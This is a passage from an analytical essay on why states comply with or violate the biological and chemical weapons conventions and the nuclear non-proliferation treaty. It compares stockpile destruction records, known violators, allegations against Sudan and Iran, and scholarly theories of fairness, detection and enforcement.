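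Giving notice of withdrawal from the Chemical Weapons Convention would have made little sense before Russia's poisonings. A government that announced it was leaving and then poisoned a former spy would have identified itself as the culprit. It is easier to imagine Russia leaving in order to use tear gas in Ukraine, but it would have lost its vote at the OPCW and undercut its denials, and the Geneva Protocol would still have prohibited the use of gas in war.

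Mines differ from chemical and biological weapons because they can deter an invader who knows about them. Finland gains something by announcing that it will build a million, and it could hardly have kept their production, or the training of soldiers to lay them, secret. A poisoner, by contrast, needs to be able to deny the act, and the Soviet military valued surprise. The five withdrawing states are also democracies that had to decide on withdrawal in public, so honesty alone does not explain their openness.

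Stigma probably matters too. When European states left the landmine ban, friendly governments expressed regret. A state that left the biological convention would in effect be announcing that it wanted germ weapons, and no government has been willing to do that. Such a strong stigma may dissuade some governments from seeking the weapons, but for one that has already decided to have them, it makes cheating more attractive than leaving.

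## How other parties behaved, and how an unequal nuclear treaty compares

Most parties to the biological and chemical conventions have never faced a serious accusation of breaking them, so looking only at the Soviet Union, Syria and Russia would make equal rules seem weaker than they are. The rest of the record includes states that gave up their chemical weapons, a few lesser-known breaches, and the states that broke the unequal nuclear treaty.

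### The destruction of the declared stockpiles

Eight states declared chemical weapons to the OPCW, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. On 7 July 2023 a plant in Kentucky destroyed the last of these weapons, a rocket filled with sarin. OPCW (2023) put the total destroyed at 72,304 tonnes. Russia and the United States had held more than 90% of that total.

| State | Declared stockpile | Finished destroying it | Known to have kept something back |
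|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 16 tonnes | 2007 | No |
| South Korea | Not published | 2008 | No |
| India | About 1,000 tonnes | 2009 | No |
| Syria | 1,308 tonnes | 2016 | Yes, bombs, rockets and agents |
| Russia | 39,967 tonnes | 2017 | Yes, Novichoks |
| Libya | About 25 tonnes of mustard gas, plus precursors | 2018 | Yes, filled shells and bombs |
| Iraq | Remnants in two sealed bunkers | 2018 | No |
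| United States | Nearly 30,000 tonnes | 2023 | No |

Russia and the United States, the two largest holders of chemical weapons, both missed the convention's extended deadline of April 2012. The original deadline was April 2007, and only one extension was allowed. Nayan (2023), in *The Chemical Disarmament and the United States*, notes that the American date changed a few times. In December 2011 the parties voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to let the late states finish destroying their stockpiles under closer reporting. The decision also covered Libya, so it was not simply a favour to great powers.

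The United States spent decades destroying its chemical weapons under inspection, but the treaty was probably not its reason for destroying them. In 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature, Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of the stockpile because the weapons were old and some were leaking.

### Parties with a reason to cheat

India has fought wars with both China and Pakistan. In 1992 it signed a joint declaration with Pakistan in which each said it had no chemical weapons. Five years later, after joining the convention, India declared about 1,000 tonnes of mustard gas. It could have tried to keep deceiving Pakistan, its main rival, but it let inspectors in and kept complying through a war between the two countries in 1999. NACWC says India finished destroying the stockpile well ahead of the OPCW's schedule, but the OPCW had already given India two extra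 years, and India beat the new deadline by only a few weeks.

India accepted the chemical weapons ban, which applies equally to all members, and kept to it, but has refused to join the nuclear treaty, which it calls discriminatory. Comparing these decisions holds the country and its neighbours constant, but not its interest in the weapons. India wanted nuclear weapons and had little use for mustard gas, so it could have made the same choices without caring about fairness. Egypt, by contrast, joined the nuclear treaty in 1981 but has stayed out of the chemical convention, because it ties joining to the issue of Israel's nuclear weapons.

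South Korea declared its chemical weapons stockpile and destroyed it by 2008, although its main enemy, North Korea, has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. South Korea asked for secrecy, so the OPCW calls it only "a State Party" in its documents. South Korea's defence ministry estimates that North Korea has 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and in 2017 the nerve agent VX killed the half-brother of North Korea's leader at Kuala Lumpur airport.

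The South Korean government cannot have expected the North to disarm in return. It could give up gas because it has a strong army and a nuclear-armed ally, the United States. It has not joined the landmine ban because it relies on mines along its northern border. Finland and Poland have also given up gas but want to keep mines.

Iraqi gas attacks killed or injured tens of thousands of Iranians in the 1980s. Iran joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, while Iraq stayed outside it until 2009. Iran said it had developed a chemical weapons capability late in the war and then dismantled it. Since 2018 the United States has accused Iran of incomplete declarations, including failing to declare chemical munitions it allegedly sent to Libya in 1987. The United States also suspects Iran of turning medical drugs into incapacitating weapons. No international body has confirmed these charges,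 so Iran may be complying with the main ban, but its record is less clear than India's or South Korea's.

### How far compliance can be known

Inspectors know most about what governments choose to show them. The OPCW completed 98 per cent of its planned industry inspections in 2023 and aimed for 200 in 2024, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2024), but these inspections cover only declared plants. Inspectors also watched Russia destroy its declared stockpile for about fifteen years, and this did not reveal the Novichoks.

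Finding undeclared chemical weapons is difficult even when the host government cooperates. By March 2026 the OPCW had identified 26 problems with Syria's declarations and resolved only seven, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). In January 2026, inspectors went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders. Syrian officials told them that the cylinders had left the base a month earlier and had reportedly been scrapped.

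The biological convention has no inspections, so a clean record under it means little more than that nobody has revealed a violation. Its established violations came to light through defectors, a lost war or a change of government. A stable government with loyal scientists might violate it without leaving evidence for outsiders to find. Small chemical stocks could also be hidden, though less easily. India and South Korea have probably complied, since nothing has emerged against them in almost thirty years, but nobody can prove it.

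### South Africa, Iraq and Libya

South Africa ratified the biological convention in 1975. Six years later its military began Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological programme led by Wouter Basson, an army doctor. Much of the evidence came out in 1998 at the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the crimes of the apartheid era. One list of the programme's products included cigarettes and chocolates containing anthrax, and sugar containing salmonella.

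These products were meant for murdering people and had no use on a battlefield. South Africa's government also killed its opponents in other ways, so Project Coast, like Russia's poisonings, broke a rule that binds all parties equally for only a small gain. The government closed the programme in the early 1990s. Britain and the United States protested privately in 1994, and a South African court acquitted Basson of all charges in 2002.

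Iraq signed the biological convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, after the Gulf War, when the Security Council demanded it. By then Iraq had filled more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads with anthrax, botulinum toxin or aflatoxin. A state that has signed but not ratified a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but is not yet bound by all its terms. So Iraq's clearest breach came after ratification, when it kept its main germ factory, Al Hakam, under civilian cover and lied to United Nations inspectors about it.

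Those inspectors had far greater powers than any treaty has given inspectors, but they needed four years to get the truth. In July 1995, Iraq admitted to producing the agents, but it admitted to filling weapons with them only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the next month.

Libya joined the chemical convention in 2004 as part of a deal to end its isolation. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new government declared several hundred shells and bombs filled with mustard gas that he had kept secret. They were too few to matter much in a war. Gaddafi may have hidden them because declaring them would have exposed the supplier, which American officials believe was Iran.

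### The allegations against Sudan

Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. The US State Department concluded in 2025 that the army had used chemical weapons in 2024, and the United States imposed new sanctions in July 2026. It has not said publicly where or when the attacks took place, according to allAfrica's *US Imposes Fresh Sanctions On Sudan Over Alleged Chemical Weapons Use* (2026).

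allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) summarises the public evidence, which comes from journalists and independent investigators. France 24 reported that aircraft dropped barrels of chlorine on a military base on 5 September 2024 and on the Al-Jaili oil refinery, then under RSF control, eight days later. Former OPCW officials interviewed eight witnesses in Nairobi. Two, questioned separately, described a military aircraft over the refinery, barrel-like objects and a strange smell, and said that about 20 workers then had trouble breathing. The former officials found the accounts credible but could not identify the substance or conclude that anyone had used a chemical weapon.

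The Washington Post reported in September 2026 on documents that pointed to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions and to chlorine diverted from civilian use. Experts the Post consulted called the material credible, but it came from Middle Eastern security officials, and several governments in the region support a side in the war.

This evidence is enough to justify an investigation, but it is much weaker than the evidence against Syria, where inspectors analysed samples and examined the cylinders. The refinery clinic's medical records, if they survive, could show when the workers fell ill and what was wrong with them.

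Sudan denies the chemical weapons allegations. Its foreign ministry called the US sanctions unlawful and accused Washington of bypassing the convention's procedures, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Rejects US Sanctions, Denies Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). Sudan's delegates said at the OPCW's November 2026 conference that a national committee was checking the allegations (SUNA's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026)). The United States says such a committee cannot replace an OPCW investigation.

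Sudan has a point about procedure, because Washington has punished it without publishing its evidence. But Sudan could settle the matter by inviting the OPCW to investigate. The OPCW's head said in March 2026 that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative and had not received a sufficiently substantiated request. He added that identifying culprits outside Syria would need a decision by the member states. This is a narrower reading of the OPCW's powers than RUSI's, and it makes an official finding against either Sudan or Russia less likely. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik, the OPCW head's successor, Dallafior, said in November that the organisation had offered Sudan technical help with an investigation.

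Sudan lost its Executive Council seat the same week. allAfrica presents this as a setback linked to the allegations, but Rwanda lost its seat in the same reshuffle of African members, so Sudan's loss may have been ordinary rotation.

### Violators of the nuclear treaty

The nuclear treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Five states have seriously broken their obligations.

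Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. After Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium for a weapon while IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. The inspectors missed the programme, which was discovered only after Iraq's defeat in 1991.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that it had given a false account of its plutonium. It withdrew in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and still has nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no other state has withdrawn, and that no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. The second claim is only narrowly true, because North Korea made its first plutonium while it was a party.

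Libya bought enrichment equipment and a bomb design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and gave them up after a deal with the United States and Britain in December 2003. Syria secretly built a facility that the IAEA judged was very likely a reactor. Israel destroyed it in 2007. The government that replaced Assad has agreed to let inspectors visit related sites.

Iran hid enrichment work for many years until exiles revealed it in 2002. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and again on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined. Nuclear sites were hit again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That September the board reported Iran to the Security Council (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution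 reporting Iran to UNSC*).

By late November 2026, inspectors had still not returned to the sites bombed in June 2025. Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The IAEA is increasingly worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has not let the agency inspect, Reuters reports in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed under the threat of attack, but it also affirmed a "firm commitment" to resume its safeguards obligations when conditions allow (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Iran's fear of attack is reasonable, though it was hiding nuclear work long before it was bombed.

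The number of violators depends partly on whom the board chooses to condemn. In 1992 it also found Romania in non-compliance because the fallen communist government had separated a tiny amount of plutonium. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. South Korea had cooperated and the quantity was very small, but its alliance with the United States probably also helped.

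### Whether the nuclear treaty restrains its members

Five violators in more than fifty years may mean that the nuclear treaty works, or that few states wanted the bomb. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations statistically. Of 13 studies that Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed, six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

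The NPT's effect is hard to measure mainly because governments choose whether to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes a government that never wanted a bomb and loses nothing by joining, one that wants a bomb but joins under pressure, and one that inherits membership from predecessors who were less interested in a bomb and is afraid to expel the inspectors. The treaty doesn't affect whether the first government seeks a bomb. But all three look the same in the data, since a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it.

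The political scientists Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to deal with this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Each observation covered one country in one year. They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty, given its other characteristics, and then matched member cases with similar non-member cases. In the matched sample, they estimated a 6.65 per cent chance that a non-member would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year, against 1.14 per cent for a member. Members were also less likely to acquire them.

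Matching can only account for factors that researchers can measure, and nobody can measure a government's secret desire for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden factor would have to be very strong to overturn their result. That offers limited reassurance, because wanting a bomb is probably the strongest cause of trying to build one. There are also few cases, and the dates of secret programmes are uncertain, so new evidence about a handful of countries could change the results. CSIS considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question.

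If Fuhrmann and Lupu are right, an unequal nuclear treaty has restrained its members considerably, which counts against the view that states will not obey unfair terms. But their study compares members with non-members, so it cannot show whether an equal nuclear ban would have worked better. Researchers could hardly repeat the study for the chemical convention, because only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it.

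### The three treaties side by side

The table counts a violation as established if the state or its successor admitted it, or if an international body or official inquiry found that it occurred. The table includes Russia because of the British inquiry into the Salisbury poisonings.

| Treaty | In force since | Parties under the ban | Established violators | Share of parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
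| Biological convention | 1975 | 189 | Soviet Union, South Africa, Iraq | 1.6% |
| Chemical convention | 1997 | 193 | Syria, Russia, Libya | 1.6% |
| Nuclear treaty | 1970 | 186, counting North Korea | Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Syria, Iran | 2.7% |

The equal treaties have the better record, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence. If the American accusations against Sudan and Iran under the chemical convention are correct, the share of its parties that have violated it rises to 2.6 per cent. The chemical convention has also been in force for only about half as long as the nuclear treaty.

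All three percentages look low because most parties never wanted the weapons. Of the eight states that declared chemical weapons, three kept some back. This better measures how well the chemical convention restrains states that have something to give up, but we can't make the same calculation for the nuclear treaty because there is no comparable list of states that secretly wanted a bomb.

Even with many more cases, the percentages could not isolate the effect of fairness. A nuclear weapon can protect a weak government from a much stronger enemy and mustard gas cannot, so the nuclear treaty would probably have more violators even if its terms were equal. But its inequality also reduces the number of violators. The five recognised nuclear powers cannot break a ban that does not apply to them, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The chemical convention binds all of these states except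 Israel, and one of them, Russia, is among its violators.

Inspections also distort the comparison. The IAEA tracks nuclear material in nearly every state without the bomb, and enriching uranium usually takes a large plant. A biological weapons laboratory can be small, and the Biological Weapons Convention gives nobody the right to inspect it. Inspections expose more violations but must also deter some governments from cheating, so their overall effect on the number of known violations is unclear.

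A violator's power affects how freely governments accuse it and what happens to it afterwards. None of the nuclear treaty's five violators had a veto in the Security Council, and foreign forces have bombed nuclear sites in three of them. The Soviet Union, which did have a veto, faced protests over its biological weapons, and Russia then received aid.

The countries in the table may offer the most informative comparison. Iraq, Libya and Syria each broke the nuclear treaty and one of the equal conventions. The United States also accuses North Korea of having biological weapons, which would violate the biological convention North Korea joined in 1987, and Iran of breaking the chemical convention. If unfair terms had driven these governments to seek the bomb, they should have behaved better under equal terms, and at least three of them did not. These three cases are imperfect tests of whether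 fair terms improve compliance, because Libya and Syria joined the chemical convention under pressure and the Security Council made Iraq ratify the biological one.

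## What explains the violations: fairness, security, detection or punishment

Iraq, Libya and Syria cheated under both equal and unequal treaty terms, so the security that a banned weapon seemed to offer, the chance of hiding it and the weakness of the penalties may explain the violations better than unfairness does. The table compares the cases on these three factors. Its column on gains is partly guesswork, because estimating a gain means comparing the banned weapon with whatever the government could lawfully have used instead.

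| Case | How it joined | Gain from the weapon | Chance of detection | Protection from punishment | Open or denied | Cost paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, biological | Freely, after helping to draft the text | Uncertain; surprise in a major war | Low, no inspections | Own veto | Denied until 1992 | Protests, lasting distrust |
| South Africa, biological | Freely | Small; poisons for murder | Low, no inspections | No veto | Hidden until the 1990s | Private protests |
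| Iraq, biological | Security Council demand | Large; a reserve against stronger enemies | High, UN inspectors | None | Denied until 1995 | Sanctions, air strikes |
| Libya, chemical | Deal to end its isolation | Small | Low for a few hidden shells | No veto | Hidden until Gaddafi fell | None before he fell |
| Syria, chemical | Threat of air strikes | Towns taken sooner | High for attacks, lower for stocks | Russia's veto | Denied | Air strikes, lost OPCW vote |
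| Russia, poisonings | Freely | Small advantage over a gun | High in Salisbury, lower in Russia | Own veto | Denied | Expulsions, sanctions |
| Russia, gas in Ukraine | Freely | Trenches taken more easily | High | Own veto | Denied, though state media showed it | More sanctions, no Council seat |
| North Korea, nuclear | At Soviet urging | Large; a deterrent | High once inspections began | Some, from China | Denied, then withdrew | Sanctions |
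| Iran, nuclear | Freely, under the Shah | Large, if it built a bomb | High at declared sites | Little | Denied | Sanctions, bombing |
| Finland, Poland, Baltic states, landmines | Freely | Mines against an invasion | Announced in advance | Lawful withdrawal | Open | Criticism |

Six states in the table broke an equal convention, and three of them (Iraq, Libya and Syria) had joined it under pressure. These three came under pressure from other governments because they had weapons or were suspected of wanting them, which made them likely to cheat however they joined. This could explain why cheating looks so much more common among the very few parties that joined under pressure.

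The column on protection is more informative, because only Syria and Russia repeatedly released banned chemicals where foreign laboratories could find the traces, and both could rely on Russia's veto in the UN Security Council. Violators without a veto to protect them depended on secrecy.

### Whether states usually mean to comply

The American lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, take the most generous view of governments' intentions, assuming that states generally try to keep their treaties. They admit that nobody can prove this, because a researcher would have to decide, for instance, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They find the assumption plausible because following a settled rule saves governments effort, states negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and officials feel bound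 by law.

On this view, most breaches come from unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time large changes take. This explains the late destruction of the American and Russian chemical stockpiles well, but it does not explain a secret biological weapons factory or the use of a nerve agent on a door handle.

Chayes and Chayes accept that deliberate violations happen but think they are infrequent. Their main example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences required early-warning radars to stand on a country's edge and face outward, but Krasnoyarsk was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty. Chayes and Chayes infer that governments tolerate violations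 that do not threaten the basic bargain. But Washington reacted almost as mildly to the Soviet biological programme, which did threaten that bargain, so its tolerance must have had other causes too.

Their point about officials is more useful here. Government departments run on rules, so an official who proposes to break a treaty outright "bears a heavy burden of persuasion". In the 1980s a legal unit in the US Defense Department checked each planned test of the Reagan administration's missile defence programme against the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The unit's rules were secret and no Soviet lawyer had approved them, but somebody had to make the case that each test was lawful. There is no sign that anyone in the Soviet biological programme had to do this. Even a government that values a rule may break it if nobody is responsible for raising it when it applies.

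### Treaties that ask little

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) doubt that good compliance shows good intentions. They imagine a school board member who notices that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than others, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But those orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States may likewise choose treaties they would have kept anyway. Downs and colleagues call a treaty "deep" if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it.

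Treaties that require larger changes in behaviour need heavier penalties. In one worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 per cent. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal as the cut gets larger.

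A penalty must therefore hurt the cheat at least as much as cheating helped it. "Fairness and justice must take a back seat to the correct disincentive," they write. They are referring to fairness in penalties, since retaliation in exact proportion to an offence may be fair and still fail to deter. Whether fair treaty terms help is a separate question. Tannenwald thinks they do, even for nuclear weapons, because most countries increasingly accept that their own security depends on considering other countries' security needs.

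The history of arms control gives Downs and colleagues fair support. The second American-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, SALT II, would have let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was much more ambitious and had serious compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers were built at nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced. The deep cuts in missiles and conventional forces around the end of the Cold War fit the argument less well, because they had no special provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues suggest that these cuts were less deep than they look, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was disappearing. That may be right, but a similar argument could dismiss almost any counterexample, since nobody can observe what a state would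 have done without a treaty.

Their argument undermines most of the biological and chemical conventions' good record as evidence that fairness explains compliance. The conventions required little of the many parties that had no such weapons, or of the United States, which had already decided to give up most of its own. They required far more of Syria, which cheated.

Russia's use of tear gas is harder to explain, because its army had so many other weapons that it would have lost little by complying with the ban. The theory can explain this, since even a small gain can motivate a violation when the expected penalty is smaller. But this means that shallow treaties also need some enforcement.

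States also change their behaviour for reasons other than penalties. Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changing prices, new ideas and changes of government have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. In Syria, for example, Assad's fall opened more sites to inspectors than seven years of attribution reports and penalties had.

### Inspections that reveal too much

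Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why governments often refuse stronger inspections, even if weak detection allows cheating. Inspectors who can see enough to verify a ban may also see where a country is weak, and the other side may use that knowledge in a war or an arms race.

Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. If the watcher relies on its own intelligence, a deal can hold only when

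δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]V ≥ δλB − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the watcher notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. B is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and k is what the effort costs. V is the largest reward the watcher can offer for compliance, which it withdraws if it discovers cheating. The factor δ, slightly below 1, reduces the value of later gains and losses. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

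Inspections raise τ, which helps. But if they also make the inspected state easier to attack, the other state may gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. The inspected state foresees this and keeps the inspectors out.

Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors in the 1990s appears to have come partly from fear for the regime's security. Iraq had ended its banned programmes by 1996, though it planned to revive them once sanctions stopped, and it kept obstructing inspectors. The organisation that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and some of the sites inspectors wanted to see were palaces where he lived. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. In recorded meetings, Saddam and his officials worried that giving inspectors the access they asked for would endanger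 the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

Refusing an inspection is therefore weak evidence of guilt. The case against the Soviet Union and Syria rests on defectors, samples and documents, and would hold even if both states had innocent reasons for refusing.

Better-designed inspections can sometimes ease the problem. American and Soviet negotiators rejected "anytime anywhere" inspections for their 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. They agreed after the United States proposed access to a single production site and a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving it without revealing how the permitted ones worked. Biological weapons are harder to single out, because a laboratory can make them with the same equipment it uses for vaccines.

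The biological convention does not fit the theory well. Governments agreed to it without inspections although they had poor means of detecting a violation, and Coe and Vaynman would expect no deal under those conditions unless the temptation to cheat was also low. Unlike the Soviet leadership, several negotiating states did think it was low. Wunderlich, Müller and Jakob (2021), in *WMD Compliance and Enforcement in a Changing Global Context*, note that these states considered biological weapons to be of little military use.

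Coe and Vaynman also assume that everyone learns at once when a secret effort succeeds. The Soviet Union kept finished weapons hidden for years, so the expected penalty was even lower than their formula implies. But a state cannot use weapons nobody knows about to win concessions from a rival, which is the main reason to arm in the model.

### Fair bargaining and later compliance

Hardly anyone has directly tested whether fairness improves arms control. The closest attempt is Cecilia Albin and Daniel Druckman's *Bargaining over Weapons*, a statistical study of twenty negotiations, ten bilateral and ten multilateral. They asked whether the talks went better when negotiators followed principles of procedural justice (how the parties treat each other during bargaining) and distributive justice (how the agreement divides benefits and burdens).

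Procedural justice had a strong effect in the two-party talks, though about half of those cases accounted for most of it. It had no such effect in the multiparty talks, where distributive justice was associated with more substantial agreements. The multiparty result is more relevant to the biological and chemical conventions, and it suggests that fair terms may help many states reach more substantial agreements.

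The link between fair bargaining and better agreements does not show that governments then keep those agreements. *Negotiating effectively*, Albin and Druckman's companion study of environmental talks, defines effectiveness as how much the parties agreed on, how quickly, and how comprehensively. A treaty can score well on all three while a signatory builds the banned weapon. Twenty cases also cannot rule out that good relations between governments explain both the fair bargaining and the better agreements.

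Druckman and Wagner report that peace agreements in civil wars lasted longer when their terms followed principles of equality. This is somewhat better evidence, because how long an agreement lasts is closer to compliance than whether it is signed. But former enemies in one country can usually see whether the other side is keeping its word, and can go back to fighting if it is not. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention cannot detect violations or respond with force so easily.

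### A simple model

The competing explanations fit into one inequality. A party violates a treaty when

G > L + pS.

G is what the government gains from the violation compared with its lawful alternatives. L is the weight it puts on obeying a rule it regards as legitimate, p is the chance that others detect the violation and can show who did it, and S is the penalty that would follow. All four are the government's own estimates, which may be wrong. The right side is the threshold the gain must exceed.

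The numbers below are invented and only show how the parts interact. The gain is 10 in every row.

| Situation | L | p | S | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor detection | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 4 | Violates |
| Good detection | 2 | 0.6 | 20 | 14 | Complies |
| Good detection, but a veto | 2 | 0.6 | 5 | 5 | Violates |

In the first row, the penalty is heavy but unlikely. Better detection raises the threshold from 4 to 14, and the government complies. In the last row, a veto leaves only the penalties that other governments impose on their own, so the threshold falls to 5 and the government violates the treaty even though detection is as good as before.

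The Soviet biological programme resembles the first row of the table, because the convention had no inspectors, though Moscow also had a veto in the Security Council. A stronger Council would have done little about a laboratory nobody had found. Syria's later attacks resemble the last row. Investigators could establish who dropped the chlorine, but Russia blocked the heaviest penalties, so more inspectors would have done little to stop the attacks.

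Oil tankers complied with pollution rules more often once detection and penalties improved together. Until 1978 an international agreement mainly limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, and Downs and colleagues report discharges of three to thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which inspectors can check in port. A port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and almost every owner complied. Ports have this power because tankers have to enter them, but no state has comparable power over Russia.

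Iraq and North Korea kept cheating despite inspectors and severe penalties, which fits the model only if the gain was very large or their leaders misjudged the risk. Security explains these two cases better than it explains the others, but outside protection also mattered. Wunderlich and colleagues note that China accepted some sanctions on North Korea but opposed harsher ones. They conclude that enforcement of the nuclear treaty does not work unless the great powers share some resolve.

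The inequality treats a state as one person, which is misleading for tear gas in Ukraine. For an officer at the front, S is close to zero unless his own commanders punish him, so he may use gas even if the state loses by it.

### Legitimacy that has gone and legitimacy that is outweighed

A government may break a rule because it no longer respects the rule, meaning L has fallen. Or it may respect the rule as much as before but break it because the gain is too large to pass up. One usually cannot tell from a single serious violation which happened. In the first row of the invented example, the government violates with L at 2, and it would still violate if L dropped to 0 and the threshold fell from 4 to 2.

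A government's choice reveals more about L when the gain is small. With a gain of 3, the same government complies if L is 2 and violates if L is 0. More generally, a violation implies that L was less than G − pS. A violation for a huge gain is therefore consistent with almost any L, but a violation for a small gain when detection was likely implies that L was close to zero.

The attack in Salisbury is the strongest example of this, since a nerve agent offered little that a gun did not and Russia could expect some penalty. Unless Russian leaders badly misjudged the risk, they gave the ban hardly any weight. L may even have been negative if breaking the rule was part of the attraction, which Hughes's account of a public demonstration allows. South Africa's poisoned chocolates also suggest a low L, but less strongly, because the risk of detection was small. We can infer least from the Soviet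 programme, since nobody knows how large a gain its planners expected.

A low L may mean that legitimacy was never there, rather than that it disappeared. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) presents the Skripal attack as a sign that a once strong norm is eroding, and says that Russia undermined a rule it had helped to create. But Russia left the Novichoks out of its declaration when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Its respect for the ban was partial from the beginning, and the later destruction of its declared stockpile does not prove that this respect had grown.

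Fairness can also affect compliance through other governments. If they think a treaty is fair, they may be more willing to accept inspections, which raises p, and to punish violators, which raises S. There is evidence of the reverse under the nuclear treaty, where Wunderlich and colleagues describe how leading non-aligned states have blocked stronger verification and enforcement, citing the nuclear powers' failure to disarm. When the IAEA's board criticised Iran's lack of cooperation in June 2004, the non-aligned group demanded that the agency close its file on the country. Some of this was probably solidarity with a fellow member rather than a judgement about fairness, but the treaty's unequal terms gave the group a defensible argument.

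Equal votes at the OPCW let the other parties attribute attacks to Syria and suspend its vote over Russia's objections. So fairness may improve compliance more by winning support for enforcement than by changing the mind of a government that wants the weapon. It does little where a great power can block enforcement.

### What denial and restraint show

The political scientist Richard Price gives the norm against chemical weapons more credit. In *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, Price (1995) asked why these weapons carry a moral stigma that most new weapons never acquired. After the Ghouta attack, he argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* (Price, 2013) that a norm can remain valid when someone breaks it, depending on how the violator justifies itself and how others respond. Both sides in Syria denied using gas, which in his view confirmed that no government seeking acceptance could admit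 to it.

But a state can benefit from denial even when L is zero, because denial can lower both p and S. Opinion research shows how hard it is to tell belief from caution. In *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2021) asked Americans about using chemical weapons, directly and through list experiments. In a list experiment, people say how many statements they agree with but not which ones. Only some people's lists include the sensitive statement, so the difference between the groups' averages shows what share agree with it. Between 10 and 17 per cent hid their real view when asked directly. If citizens hide their views in an anonymous survey, diplomats trying to avoid sanctions will surely do so too.

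But people have a reason to hide a view only if they expect others to disapprove of it. Denial is therefore decent evidence that the audience holds the norm, but it is poor evidence that the speaker shares it.

A government that respected the chemical convention would have used no gas in war at all, so restraint in the choice of weapon seems to be weak evidence of respect for it, even though the violator gives something up. Assad mostly kept to chlorine after 2013, and Russia has used no known nerve agent on the Ukrainian front.

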